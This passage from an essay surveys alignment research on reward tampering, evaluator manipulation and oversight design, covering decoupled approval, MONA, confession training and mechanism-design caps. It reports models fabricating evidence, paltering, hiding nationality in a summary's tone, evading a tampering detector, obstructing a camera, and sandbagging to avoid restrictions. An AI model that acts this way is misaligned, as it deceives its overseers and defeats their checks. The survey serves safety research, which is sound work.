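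*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in a shopping assistant trained to satisfy users. When a product lacked a feature the user wanted, the assistant claimed the product had it 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterwards. The model's internal probabilities changed less than its claims did, which suggests that it still had the information but no longer relied on it when answering.

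Liang and colleagues also measured how much different kinds of misleading language reduced the benefit users got from their purchases. The harm associated with paltering (misleading someone with true statements) nearly doubled after training and exceeded the harm from unverified claims. An evaluator who checks only whether each statement is true will miss paltering. Milgrom's result likewise requires the buyer to notice what the salesman has left out.

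Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) came close to testing the linear case directly in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. One language model played a prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, and another played a juror. The prosecutor earned reward in proportion to how far it raised the juror's belief in guilt, plus a small amount for using the right format. A Bayesian juror's average belief can't rise if its starting belief is accurate across the cases. But when the juror started at 0.1, a prosecutor model with 4 billion parameters raised its belief by 0.49 on average before training and by 0.86 afterwards. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six.

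The prosecutor fabricated evidence more often after training against a more resistant juror. It did so in nearly all games when the juror started at 0.1, compared with 73% when the juror started at 0.5. In Milgrom's model, scepticism leads the salesman to reveal the facts because he can't state falsehoods. If the evaluator doesn't verify claims, an agent can respond to scepticism by inventing evidence.

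Some of the fabrication may not have been deliberate, because the trained models were worse than earlier versions at recognising their fabricated claims when asked whether those claims were true. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in belief, but the reward didn't distinguish them from dishonest ones. Combining guidance on acceptable methods with penalties for unacceptable ones gave the best balance between persuasion and honesty. Teaching the models to detect fabrication didn't reliably help on its own.

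Training on preferences doesn't increase every kind of deception. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) examines models that respond to harmful requests with answers that look compliant but don't work. Across six public models, those trained on preferences faked compliance no more often than those trained only on examples. Six models are too few to rule out a modest difference, and faking compliance differs from winning a rater's approval.

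### The reward for looking certain

A pessimistic rule rewards the agent more than an expected-score rule does for removing the evaluator's doubt, whether the agent offers proof or only appears certain. The rule that most encourages honest disclosure to a careful evaluator therefore also most increases the reward for deceiving a careless one. If the agent convinces the evaluator that a faulty rewrite is sound, its reward rises by 2.4 (from 6.6 to 9) under the expected-score rule and by 5.7 (from 3.3 to 9) under the pessimistic exponential rule at β = 2.

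Under the pessimistic reward, the last doubts matter most. Raising the evaluator's probability from 0.95 to 1 adds 2.6 to the pessimistic reward but only 0.4 to the expected score. Suppose a model's rewrite is probably sound, but the model hasn't tested it on empty files. If the evaluator would otherwise be certain, admitting this could lower the model's reward by 2.6 points. The model would learn to leave the warning out, unless the principal separately rewards accurate reports.

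Ordinary training already discourages agents from admitting uncertainty. When the shopping assistant had no information about a feature, it expressed uncertainty 62.3% of the time before training and 9.7% afterwards, while false assurances rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters often prefer a confident, slightly wrong answer to a hedged, accurate one, though it offers no new measurements. In the study by Wen and colleagues, training also led people to express complete confidence in more wrong answers to reading questions. The study's payment scheme discouraged people from reporting doubt, so their confidence ratings aren't reliable probabilities. None of these experiments trained a model on a pessimistic reward, so they don't show how much pessimism would add to the problem.

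An agent that can't remove the evaluator's doubts, honestly or otherwise, can avoid raising them by doing conventional work. Suppose conclusive evidence is possible for only some rewrites, and the agent reveals whatever evidence exists but can't tell in advance which rewrites will have it. Under the pessimistic exponential form, a rewrite earns an average of 6.6 when evidence is available and 3.3 when it isn't, so it beats the plain answer only if evidence is available at least 82% of the time. Below that, the agent keeps making small, familiar changes, even though rewrites are worth more on average. It might also try to make the evaluator value familiar work more highly, which would change the evaluator's values, not just its factual beliefs.

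## What if the agent can change what the evaluator comes to value?

An assistant that works for the same person for months can affect what that person wants. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes an assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are and learns to maximise the satisfaction they report. It may learn to shift the user's tastes towards things that are easy to provide, or to get the user to give high ratings in general.

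In the speed-up example, suppose the user hasn't decided whether speed or readable code matters more. A rewrite is worth 9 to a user who settles on speed and 1 to a user who settles on readability. If 70% of users would settle on speed without prompting, the rewrite earns 6.6 on average. If the agent first shows them a dramatic speed test and 90% settle on speed, the same rewrite earns 8.2, so the agent can increase its reward without misleading anyone about a fact.

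The risk grows when an agent learns its values while it is already acting. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, points out that such an agent needs some initial values to have any reason to act, and that these can affect which new values it learns.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns its reward function while trying to score well on it. Here, a reward function scores each complete history *h*, meaning everything the agent did and observed. The learning process gives each reward function *R* a probability *P(R | h)*.

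In their example, a child chooses which parent to ask whether to become a banker or a doctor, then adopts the answer as a goal. Success is easier in banking, so the child gets a reward of 10 with the banker goal and 1 with the doctor goal.

The learning process is riggable if the agent's policy π can change the average reward function that it will learn. It is unriggable if

*Σ P(h | π) e(h)*, where *e(h) = Σ P(R | h) R*,

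is the same for every policy, both at the start and from any later point. The first sum runs over histories and the second over reward functions.

The process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on the environment μ, which the agent can't alter. The agent's experience then matters only as evidence about μ:

*P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)*.

The child's learning process can be of either kind, depending on what the parents would say.

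| What the child knows about the parents | Learning process | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, and "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely | uninfluenceable | Either parent reveals the same fact |
| Each is equally likely to give either answer, independently | unriggable but influenceable | The odds are the same with either parent, but when they disagree, the child's choice of parent decides the goal |
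| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | riggable | The child chooses the goal by choosing the parent |

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable because, by the law of iterated expectations, no policy can change the agent's average future estimate of a fixed fact. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly over a larger set of environments, that produces the same average reward function after every history and therefore the same best behaviour.

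However, the equivalent process may use strange reward functions. In the table's middle row, it gives the child 1.5 times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward if both parents would say "banker", and half the banker reward plus half the doctor reward if they disagree. Once the mother has said "banker", these two cases are equally likely, and their rewards average to the ordinary banker reward.

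An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent should earn a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it earns one if its side loses. Whether or not it does, there is an even chance that the reward will be for white winning, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap the rewards, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The prosecutor who designs an investigation similarly gains without changing the judge's average belief.

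### Questions the agent would rather not ask

A riggable process can make an agent choose something worse by every standard it might adopt. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", and the child loses 1 point for asking the mother. Under the banker goal, asking the mother scores 9 and asking the father scores 10. Under the doctor goal, the scores are 0 and 1. Asking the father is better under both goals, but the child asks the mother, because asking her makes banker the goal and scores 9, while asking him makes doctor the goal and scores 1.

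Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts such a certain loss. Every riggable process leads the agent to accept one under some relabelling of the reward functions it learns.

They also tested the example in a small grid world. The agent could collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, and each step reduced the reward by 0.1. The standard agent gave the two goals equal weight until it asked a parent. The researchers compared it with an uninfluenceable agent whose goal was whatever the mother would say if asked, and they treated the mother's answer as correct.

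| Parents' answers | Standard agent's behaviour | Reward it expects | Correct reward | Uninfluenceable agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, with even odds | asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the standard agent already knows what the mother would say, but its goal doesn't change until she says it, so it makes a pointless trip. In the second row, it knows that both parents would say "doctor" and avoids them, because staying undecided lets it count half of the banker's 10. A model that learns from its user's corrections could have the same reason to avoid asking a question when it expects an inconvenient answer.

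### Judging plans by the current reward function

Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish exploiting a badly specified reward from tampering, in which the agent changes the process that produces the reward. An agent can tamper with the reward function, the feedback used to train the reward function, or the information the agent receives, for example by gluing a picture in front of a camera. Rigging is a form of feedback tampering.

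Everitt and Hutter look for these incentives in causal diagrams. A variable is at risk if the agent's action can affect it and it can affect the reward in some way other than by informing the agent's later choices. They don't expect isolation or encryption to stop a capable enough agent, so their remedies change the agent's objective to remove that causal path.

One remedy is to judge every plan by the current reward function, even if the plan would change that function. In the running example, an agent earns 1 point for each diamond it brings to a goal area and loses 1 for each rock. Suppose it could edit the function so that rocks also earn a point, then bring three rocks. This plan would score 3 under the edited function, but it scores −3 under the current one, so the agent has no reason to make the edit.

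But the agent may now have a reason to resist legitimate changes. If it foresees that a new reward function would change its later behaviour, by its current standards it should stop the user from updating the function. It loses that reason if it plans as if the current function will always guide its behaviour. Everitt and Hutter call an agent weakly corrigible if it has no incentive to prevent such updates. A strongly corrigible agent would also repair a broken channel for corrections and avoid changes that the user might later object to but couldn't easily reverse.

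The remedy uses the current reward function to score plans that nobody has seen carried out. If the function overrates a confident tone, the agent will exploit that until someone updates the function.

### What the evaluator would have valued

Armstrong and colleagues use an envelope to illustrate another remedy. If somebody wrote a reward function and sealed it in an envelope an hour ago, an agent told to maximise it can't influence its goal. If the goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the reward function itself. The remedy is to use the reward function that people *would have* written if they had never turned the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but that reveals nothing about what people would have written.

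The same construction makes any learning process uninfluenceable. The principal picks a default policy π₀ and asks which reward function the process would have produced if the agent had followed it:

*P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h)*.

In the grid world, the default policy was to walk to the mother, so the uninfluenceable agent's goal was the answer she would have given.

The agent has to estimate the result of a policy it may never follow, and the default has to be a good way to find out what people want. The principal also has to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for the agent to identify them, a problem Armstrong and colleagues leave open. Uesato and colleagues summarise a simpler version for question-answering systems, in which developers never use an answer as training feedback if a human supervisor sees it, so the system can't earn reward by influencing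 the reader.

### Feedback on an action the agent didn't take

Uesato and colleagues propose decoupled approval, which separates the action the agent takes from the action it gets feedback on. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It takes one, asks the evaluator how good the other would be, and trains only on that answer. The evaluator's approval is supposed to account for long-term consequences, so the agent maximises only its next approval.

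For example, suppose honest work deserves an approval of 1. Pressing a button deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives next. If the agent receives feedback on the action it takes, pressing the button earns 10 and work earns 1. Under decoupled approval, if the agent presses the button with probability *p*, the average feedback is

*work: 1 + 10p*

*button: 0 + 10p*.

Work is ahead by 1 for every value of *p*. Uesato and colleagues prove that tampering doesn't change the average training update if it adds the same amount to the feedback on every action.

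Changing someone's values often breaks this condition. An agent that persuades its user to prefer familiar work raises only the scores of familiar work. If the button added 10 only to feedback about pressing it, the averages would be 1 for work and 10*p* for the button, so training would favour the button once the agent pressed it more than a tenth of the time. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing. They suspect the method can still work if these actions are rare enough, but don't prove it.

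The experiments tested the method in a simulated 3D world where the agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks encoded the feedback, so the agent could change its feedback by moving the blocks. Some agents used policy gradients and others used Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action.

| Training feedback | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
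| Ordinary rewards and a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the reduction in tampering came from replacing long-term rewards with approval of single actions. Agents trained on approval tampered when a block lay on their route but didn't go looking for one. Decoupling reduced tampering further. With policy gradients, it fell to 6%, the same rate as for an agent that had nothing to gain from moving the blocks.

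The tampering detector caught all the tampering when the researchers checked it on a separate agent. But an agent trained against the detector learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting the detector off. In tests by Wong and colleagues, agents trained against monitors learned to evade them in much the same way.

These results assume a very good evaluator. The approval scores came from a network that had learned the task from untampered rewards, whereas a person would have to judge actions without seeing what they lead to. The agents also trained for about 100 million steps, far more than people could give feedback on.

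### Cohen's evaluator and the incentive to misreport

Michael Cohen's 2019 proposal, *Not Deceiving the Evaluator*, changes how the agent interprets a reward. The agent assumes that the evaluator has a fixed utility function, starts with some beliefs about the world, and updates them by Bayes' rule. It also assumes that each reward shows how much the evaluator values the world, given the evaluator's beliefs about it. The agent uses the rewards to infer the utility function, then maximises that utility according to its own beliefs about the world. Inverse reward design similarly treats a written reward function as evidence of what its designer wants.

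Such an agent benefits from informative rewards. Suppose it chooses a number from 0 to 10 twice, and the evaluator is equally likely to value high numbers or low ones. Choosing n is worth n in the first case and −n in the second. If the agent ignores the reward and makes the same choice twice, its total averages 0. If it tries 5, then picks 10 after a positive reward or 0 after a negative one, its total averages 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × (−5) = 5.

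Now suppose the agent can disguise a situation worth −1 as one worth 10, so that the evaluator is 80% sure it is the good one. The disguise would earn an average reward of 7.8. An ordinary agent would use it, but Cohen's agent knows that the situation is really worth −1. Cohen conjectures, without proof, that his agent never tries to deceive the evaluator, because a better-informed evaluator gives more informative rewards.

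The utility function in this model is fixed before the agent acts, so the agent can't change it. If a real user's values change, the agent will mistakenly treat later rewards as evidence about the original values.

A reader raised a different objection, that the evaluator may have reason to deceive the agent. Suppose the agent thinks a rewrite has an 80% chance of being sound, while the evaluator thinks the chance is 50%. If the evaluator honestly reports that a faulty rewrite is worth 1, the agent values the rewrite at 7.4 and chooses it over the plain answer, worth 6. But the evaluator values the rewrite at only 5. By claiming that a faulty one is worth −10, the evaluator lowers the agent's estimate to 5.2 and gets the plain answer.

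Cohen agreed that honest reporting isn't the evaluator's best response to the agent's policy, so the proposed pair of policies is not an equilibrium. If the agent expected exaggeration, it would discount the reports, and the evaluator would then have to exaggerate more. Cohen doubted that games of this kind always have a pair of policies that are each optimal given true beliefs about the other.

Every finite game has an equilibrium if both sides can randomise, by a theorem John Nash published in 1950. When the two sides share the same beliefs and goals, the best joint plan is an equilibrium, because neither side can improve on it alone. When their beliefs differ, an equilibrium still exists, but the evaluator's reports may carry no information in it, and the agent then ignores them.

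Cohen didn't consider this a big problem, because he thought a human evaluator would be wise to report honestly and not assume that they know something the AI doesn't. In the example, honest reporting is better if 80% of rewrites are sound, because it yields 7.4 on average and exaggeration yields 6. If only half are sound, exaggeration is better, because it still yields 6 and honest reporting yields 5.

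### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed and tested the step-by-step method that Lindner described on AXRP. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it. MONA replaces those later rewards with the evaluator's forecast:

*reward for a step = immediate reward + approval*.

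Suppose an agent can spend a step changing its user's tastes, which lowers its reward now by 0.5 and raises later rewards by 2. Ordinary training favours this step by 1.5 points. Under MONA, the agent loses 0.5 by taking it, unless the evaluator approves of the step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that under MONA the agent has no incentive to control later situations or rewards, but it still has an incentive to influence the approval it gets for the current step.

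The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks, using the same feedback for both. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, even if they covered little of the problem. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass, so its code earned high rewards but did badly on the researchers' own tests. With MONA, it earned lower rewards but wrote better code.

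In the second task, the model had to summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then make a decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model almost never mentioned nationality but conveyed it through tone. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and its decisions were more accurate than they could have been without that information. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality. When the researchers switched the nationality labels, its score hardly changed, while the ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply.

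The third task was a grid world in which the agent was meant to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in. Agents that planned far ahead learned to obstruct the camera with one block so that they could push both in and collect the reward for each. An agent trained with MONA and accurate approval pushed in a single block. When the approval was noisy, agents had to plan further ahead to complete the task, but they still avoided the hack over a range of planning horizons.

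Approval works this way only if it doesn't depend on outcomes. In a variation of the loan task, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model finish each case and used its score as the approval. The model being trained soon learned to pass nationality to the frozen copy through the tone of its summaries. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces the camera result and adds several kinds of learned approval, to begin testing how much approval can depend on outcomes before the method fails. If approval depends entirely on outcomes, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

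MONA can't prevent gaming that takes only one step. The programming model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, and a chatbot could still flatter its user. The principal therefore has to make each step small enough for the evaluator to judge well.

MONA also discourages good strategies that the evaluator doesn't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be unlikely to produce such a move, because nobody would have approved it in advance. They intend the method for agents whose work people can no longer evaluate reliably. They don't recommend it for current systems, where they would improve monitoring first.

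### What the evaluator can't learn

Suppose an evaluator believes that half of all rewrites are sound, but 90% are. If the evaluator has to approve work in advance, a rewrite earns 5 points and the plain answer earns 6, so the agent never submits a rewrite. The principal loses 2.2 points per request, and the mistake may never be discovered. Watching a few rewrites in use would correct the evaluator's belief, but an agent rewarded for those results could then try to influence them.

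The evaluator's values can also improve with experience. After a month with a fast program that nobody can maintain, a user may reasonably decide that readable code matters more. A reward based on what the user would have wanted without the agent would not reflect this change of mind. But if the reward followed every change of mind, the agent could also earn reward by manipulating the user. Everitt and Hutter suggest asking what initiated a change and whom it benefits, but both may be hard for an evaluator to determine. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

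A principal could let the evaluator learn only between rounds of training. The evaluator would study the results of a random sample of work, including some rewrites it hadn't approved, and then keep its standards fixed during the next round. Within a round, the agent would gain nothing by trying to change those standards. But over many rounds, the evaluator would come to favour whatever had produced good-looking results, so the pressure to game those results would return, though more slowly.

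## Can rewards get the agent to disclose what it knows?

An evaluator that has to approve work in advance would judge it better if it knew everything the agent knows. Christiano's informed oversight problem arises when the evaluator knows less. A rewrite that only the agent knows is faulty then still earns 6.6, while the plain answer earns 6. The principal could instead reward the agent for revealing the fault.

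It is simple to show the evaluator how an agent computed its action if, for example, the agent is a painting model that looked up the picture it copied. It is much harder if the model memorised the picture in its parameters. Christiano also suggests training the agent to explain its actions, but an agent rewarded for high evaluations may have an incentive not to explain them, because useful information sometimes lowers the evaluation.

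In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders examines a reward that adds a bonus for informative explanations to the evaluator's score. Suppose the agent has written a faulty rewrite, which earns 6.6 if it says nothing and 1 if its explanation reveals the fault. The agent will reveal the fault only if the bonus exceeds 5.6 points. But if only explanations that reveal a fault earn the bonus, a faulty rewrite with an explanation then earns more than the plain answer, so the agent learns to write faults and report them.

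*Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* relies on penalties instead. The less likely the evaluator is to detect a forbidden action, the larger the penalty when it does. With a 1% chance of detection, the penalty for a faulty rewrite has to exceed 60 points for the rewrite to score worse on average than the plain answer. The evaluator must also flag sound rewrites less often than faulty ones, or the penalty will discourage both.

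### Scoring stated probabilities

The agent could also state how likely its work is to be right. A proper scoring rule gives it a reason to do so honestly. The best-known one is the Brier score, under which the agent loses *(q − x)²*, where *q* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the work is right and 0 if it isn't. The table shows the losses for an agent that really thinks its rewrite has a 0.7 chance of being sound.

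| Stated probability | Loss if sound | Loss if faulty | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

If *p* is the agent's real probability, the average loss is *(q − p)² + p(1 − p)*. Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero when the report is honest. If the loss were the unsquared distance between *q* and *x*, an agent whose real probability is 0.7 would lose 0.42 on average by reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 by reporting 1, so it would learn to exaggerate.

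The Brier score encourages honesty but not good work. An agent can avoid any loss by giving an answer that it knows is wrong and stating a probability of 0. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, warn that earlier methods, which rewarded calibration alone, could teach larger models this trick. They add a point for a correct answer:

*reward = x − (q − x)²*.

If the agent reports its confidence honestly, its average reward is *p − p(1 − p)*, or *p²*. This rises with *p*, so the agent does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its real confidence.

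The logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule, but it doesn't work here because its losses have no limit. If it replaced the Brier score, the agent would earn an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 for an answer with an even chance of being right, but 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with a stated probability of 0. Damani and colleagues prove that a bounded proper scoring rule avoids this problem if correctness has enough weight.

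They tested their reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The model answered questions that require facts from two paragraphs, and the researchers removed one or both paragraphs from some questions to make them much harder. The table compares the results with ordinary training, which rewards only correctness. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it was right.

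| Training | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, six other test sets | Calibration error, six other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a second model stating the confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

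The new reward nearly eliminated calibration error on the trained task, with almost no loss of accuracy. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its own uncertainty only lowered its calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence is no higher on right answers than on wrong ones. A model that is right 62.1% of the time and always gives 62.1% as its confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its average Brier loss is 0.235. The trained model's loss was 0.21, only slightly better. On unfamiliar tasks it was still badly overconfident, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

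The reward also requires the correct answer to every training question. A principal who has those answers can already reward correctness directly, so the benefit comes later, when the model states its confidence on questions nobody can check. Some of the calibration was lost even on ordinary test questions from other tasks, where the remaining error was 0.21.

Other researchers have changed the training method. *ConfTuner* fine-tunes models on a version of the Brier score and doesn't need a correct confidence level for each answer. *UCPO* finds that existing rewards for expressing uncertainty can lead to reward hacking and overconfidence. It normalises the rewards for certain and uncertain answers separately, because normalising them together biases the training updates.

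### Rewarding confessions separately

The conflict that Saunders describes disappears if admitting a fault can't lower the reward for the work. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) introduced an early method based on this idea. After answering, the model writes a report on whether it broke instructions or took unintended shortcuts. A judge rewards the report only for honesty, and the report doesn't affect the reward for the answer.

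The confession judge can still make mistakes, but *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that honesty is the easiest way to earn the confession reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the task's judge, so it learns to cheat. A false denial might also fool the confession judge half the time. But the model can easily show how it cheated, and checking one admitted fault is easier than searching a program for every fault. If the confession judge verifies honest admissions more than half the time, they earn more reward on average than false denials.

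In one experiment, a weak model judged both the answers and the confessions. The task was to write sentences with an exact number of words, and the judge was bad at counting words. The trained model learned to put "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have twelve words. As training went on, the judge became worse at detecting such failures, but the confessions became more accurate until they were almost always right.

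Later tests covered kinds of misbehaviour outside the training tasks. After training, the model was more likely to admit that its misbehaviour had made it fail an objective, except in tests of sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). In those tests, the model often admitted giving wrong answers but left out that it had done so to avoid a rule against deploying models with high scores.

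A model is less likely to confess honestly when it was confused about the task than when it deliberately cheated. Confessions may also miss problems that the report doesn't ask about, and they come after the damage is done. But the judge doesn't need to know the correct answer, so developers can train confessions on any task.

Keeping the reward for the report separate from the reward for the rewrite limits how the principal can use what the agent discloses. Suppose a faulty rewrite earns 6.6 points, an honest report always earns 2 more, and a false denial earns those 2 half the time. The agent then gets 8.6 by admitting the fault and 7.6 on average by denying it. If the principal lowered the reward for the rewrite to 1 after an admission, the agent would get only 3 by admitting the fault, so it would learn to deny it. If the principal leaves the reward at 6.6, training keeps reinforcing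 faulty rewrites. The principal can still use confessions to warn users or to find loopholes worth closing before the next round of training.

### Reports followed by actions

A principal may also want to learn what an agent can do and what it wants before deciding how much freedom to give it. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), a preliminary paper from September, applies mechanism design, a branch of economic theory, to this problem. A mechanism is a set of rules, announced in advance, that links rewards and permissions to what the agent reports and does.

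The agent's type, *t*, describes everything about it that matters:

- the actions it can take
- its preferences, *u*
- its beliefs about the true state of the world, *θ*
- the information it will receive about *θ*

The agent knows its type and makes a report, *t̂*, which may be false. The mechanism recommends a plan, and the agent then learns more about *θ* and chooses an action, *a*. Its total payoff is

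*u(a, θ) + r(t̂, a, θ)*,

where *r* is the reward. A reward of minus infinity stands for a prohibition.

A report can be anything the agent does before deployment that affects its later treatment, such as its score in a test. When the report is a test score, an agent can hide a capability by failing on purpose, but it can't fake one it lacks. For example, a model that can't write working exploits can't pass a test that requires it to write one. Bergemann and colleagues represent this with a verification order, in which *t ⊵ t̂* means that type *t* can pass every test that type *t̂* can.

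By their revelation principle, the principal loses nothing by considering only mechanisms in which the agent reports honestly and follows the recommendation. If the agent does best by lying under some set of rules, the principal can write new rules under which the agent tells the truth and gets the outcome its lie would have produced under the old ones. This requires that if one agent can imitate a second, and the second can imitate a third, then the first can also imitate the third.

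Rewards must deter an agent from lying and disobeying together, not just from doing either alone. For example, a capable agent could pretend to be weak to get loose permissions, then use them in ways a weak agent couldn't. Bergemann and colleagues call this combination a double deviation.

They give an exact test for which behaviour rewards can produce when the rewards don't depend on *θ*. It has two parts, and both concern cycles. Suppose a type should take action *a(s)* after receiving information *s*, and let *U(a, s)* be how much it expects to like action *a* at that point. For every cycle of possible information *s₁, …, s_K* that returns to its start,

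*Σ [U(a(sₖ), sₖ) − U(a(sₖ₊₁), sₖ)] ≥ 0*.

Replacing each prescribed action with the next one in the cycle must not satisfy the agent's own preferences better in total. Rewards can't correct such a gain, because each action's reward is added once and subtracted once around the cycle, so the rewards cancel out.

The second condition applies the same idea to reports. Let *G(t, t̂)* be what type *t* expects to get under the rewards designed for type *t̂*, if it then acts however it likes. For every cycle of types in which each can imitate the next,

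*Σ [G(tₖ, tₖ) − G(tₖ, tₖ₊₁)] ≥ 0*.

*G* lets the agent choose its best action after lying, so the condition covers double deviations. Bergemann and colleagues call the combined test nested cyclical monotonicity because the second condition is built on rewards that satisfy the first.

### An agent with a steady bias

Most of their examples use the same case. The state *θ* is a number, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and only the agent observes it. The human wants the action *a* to match the state and loses *(a − θ)²*. The agent has a bias, *b*, and loses *(a − θ − b)²*, so if it is free to choose, it picks *θ + b*. For example, the state could be the right dose of a drug, and the agent could always prefer to give slightly more.

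If the human knows the bias, a reward of *−2ba* removes it:

*−(a − θ − b)² − 2ba = −(a − θ)² − 2bθ − b²*.

The last two terms don't depend on the action, so the agent does best by choosing *a = θ*, and the human never has to learn *θ*.

The reward no longer works if only the agent knows its bias. Suppose the bias is either 0 or 0.3, and the mechanism allows only actions from 0 to 1. To make each type choose *a = θ*, the reward must be 0 for the unbiased type and *−0.6a* for the biased type, plus a fixed payment for each report. Before any fixed payments, the types get the following average payoffs.

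| Agent's real bias | Reports a bias of 0 | Reports a bias of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.22 |
| 0.3 | −0.01 | −0.39 |

The biased agent gains 0.38 by claiming to be unbiased, so the human has to add at least 0.38 to the payment for reporting a bias of 0.3. But then the unbiased agent gets 0.16 by claiming to be biased and 0 by being honest. The sum in the second condition is −0.16 around the cycle of two types, so no fixed payments can make both types honest.

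The human can instead limit the agent's actions. With a known bias of 0.3, complete freedom costs the human 0.09 on average, and requiring the action 0.5 every time costs 0.083. A cap at 0.7 costs only 0.054, because the agent still responds to low and moderate states. When the bias is unknown, the best cap is

*1 − √(mean bias² + variance of the bias)*,

provided that no possible bias is above it. Bergemann and colleagues prove that if every type has the same capabilities, this single cap is at least as good as any menu of permissions. Asking the agent about its bias is then pointless.

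They call the mean bias "mean alignment" and treat a small variance as "interpretability". Under the best cap, for a family of symmetric distributions, lowering either the mean bias or the variance makes lowering the other more valuable. But with a mean bias of 0.31, lowering the variance helps only if the standard deviation is already below about 0.22. Above that, more variance helps, because agents with a low bias do useful work and the cap restrains the rest. Interpretability here refers only to how much training outcomes vary, which is narrower than its usual meaning. A tool that revealed each agent's bias would let the human set a separate cap for each one, which could only help.

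### When capability tests help

Tests can help when agents differ in what they can do, but they may not if a strong agent prefers to be treated as weak. Suppose a strong agent can take any action up to 1 and a weak one any action up to 0.8. If the strong agent has a bias of 0.4 and the weak one 0.1, the human would like to cap the strong agent at 0.6 and leave the weak one free up to 0.8. The strong agent would then fail the test on purpose to get the looser cap. If the two are equally common, the human does best by capping both at about 0.71, which requires no test.

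If the biases are reversed, the ideal caps are 0.9 for the strong agent and 0.6 for the weak one. The strong agent then has no reason to fail the test, and the weak one can't pass it. In general, agents don't gain by sandbagging if the cap never falls as demonstrated capability rises. Bergemann and colleagues prove that when more capable agents are less biased, the human does as well as if capability were known. When more capable agents are more biased, testing is no better than a common cap.

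Restricting models with dangerous capabilities invites sandbagging. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models underperformed after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions. They add that this can happen even if a model doesn't understand its situation, because repeated retraining can also select for behaviour that escapes detection.

### A weak monitor that chooses the rewards

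The human may get help from a monitor, a weaker model that can't do the task but can detect the strong agent's bias, perhaps by reading the agent's reasoning. The monitor may have its own bias, *w*, which makes *θ + w* its ideal action. The next table shows the human's average loss for three degrees of monitor control when *w* is 0.1.

| What the monitor chooses | Strong agent's bias is 0 | Strong agent's bias is 0.3 |
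|---|---|---|
| Whether to let the agent act or impose the action 0.5 | 0 | 0.090 |
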